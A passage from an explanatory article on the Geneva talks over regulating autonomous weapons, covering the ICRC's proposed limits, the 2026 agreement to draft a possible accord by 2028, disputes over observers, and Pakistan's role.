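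The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a missile hits it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle. Most insurgents travel by truck or motorcycle and own few tanks or radars, so together these limits would rule out most uses of autonomous weapons against them.

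On 21 November 2026 the convention's member countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement starts work on drafting rules but does not commit any country to making them binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

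People who live under drones have no direct voice in these talks. Humanitarian organisations and campaigners can raise their concerns as observers, but even that is disputed. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on its opening day over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says some states had kept observers out of earlier meetings.

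People who never consented to autonomous weapons have to rely on their own government to represent them in the Geneva talks on these weapons. Pakistan's government, which represents the residents of Waziristan there, was the first to call for a ban, in 2013, while American drones were still striking the region. Pakistan's army has since acquired armed drones, and residents have accused it of killing civilians with them.
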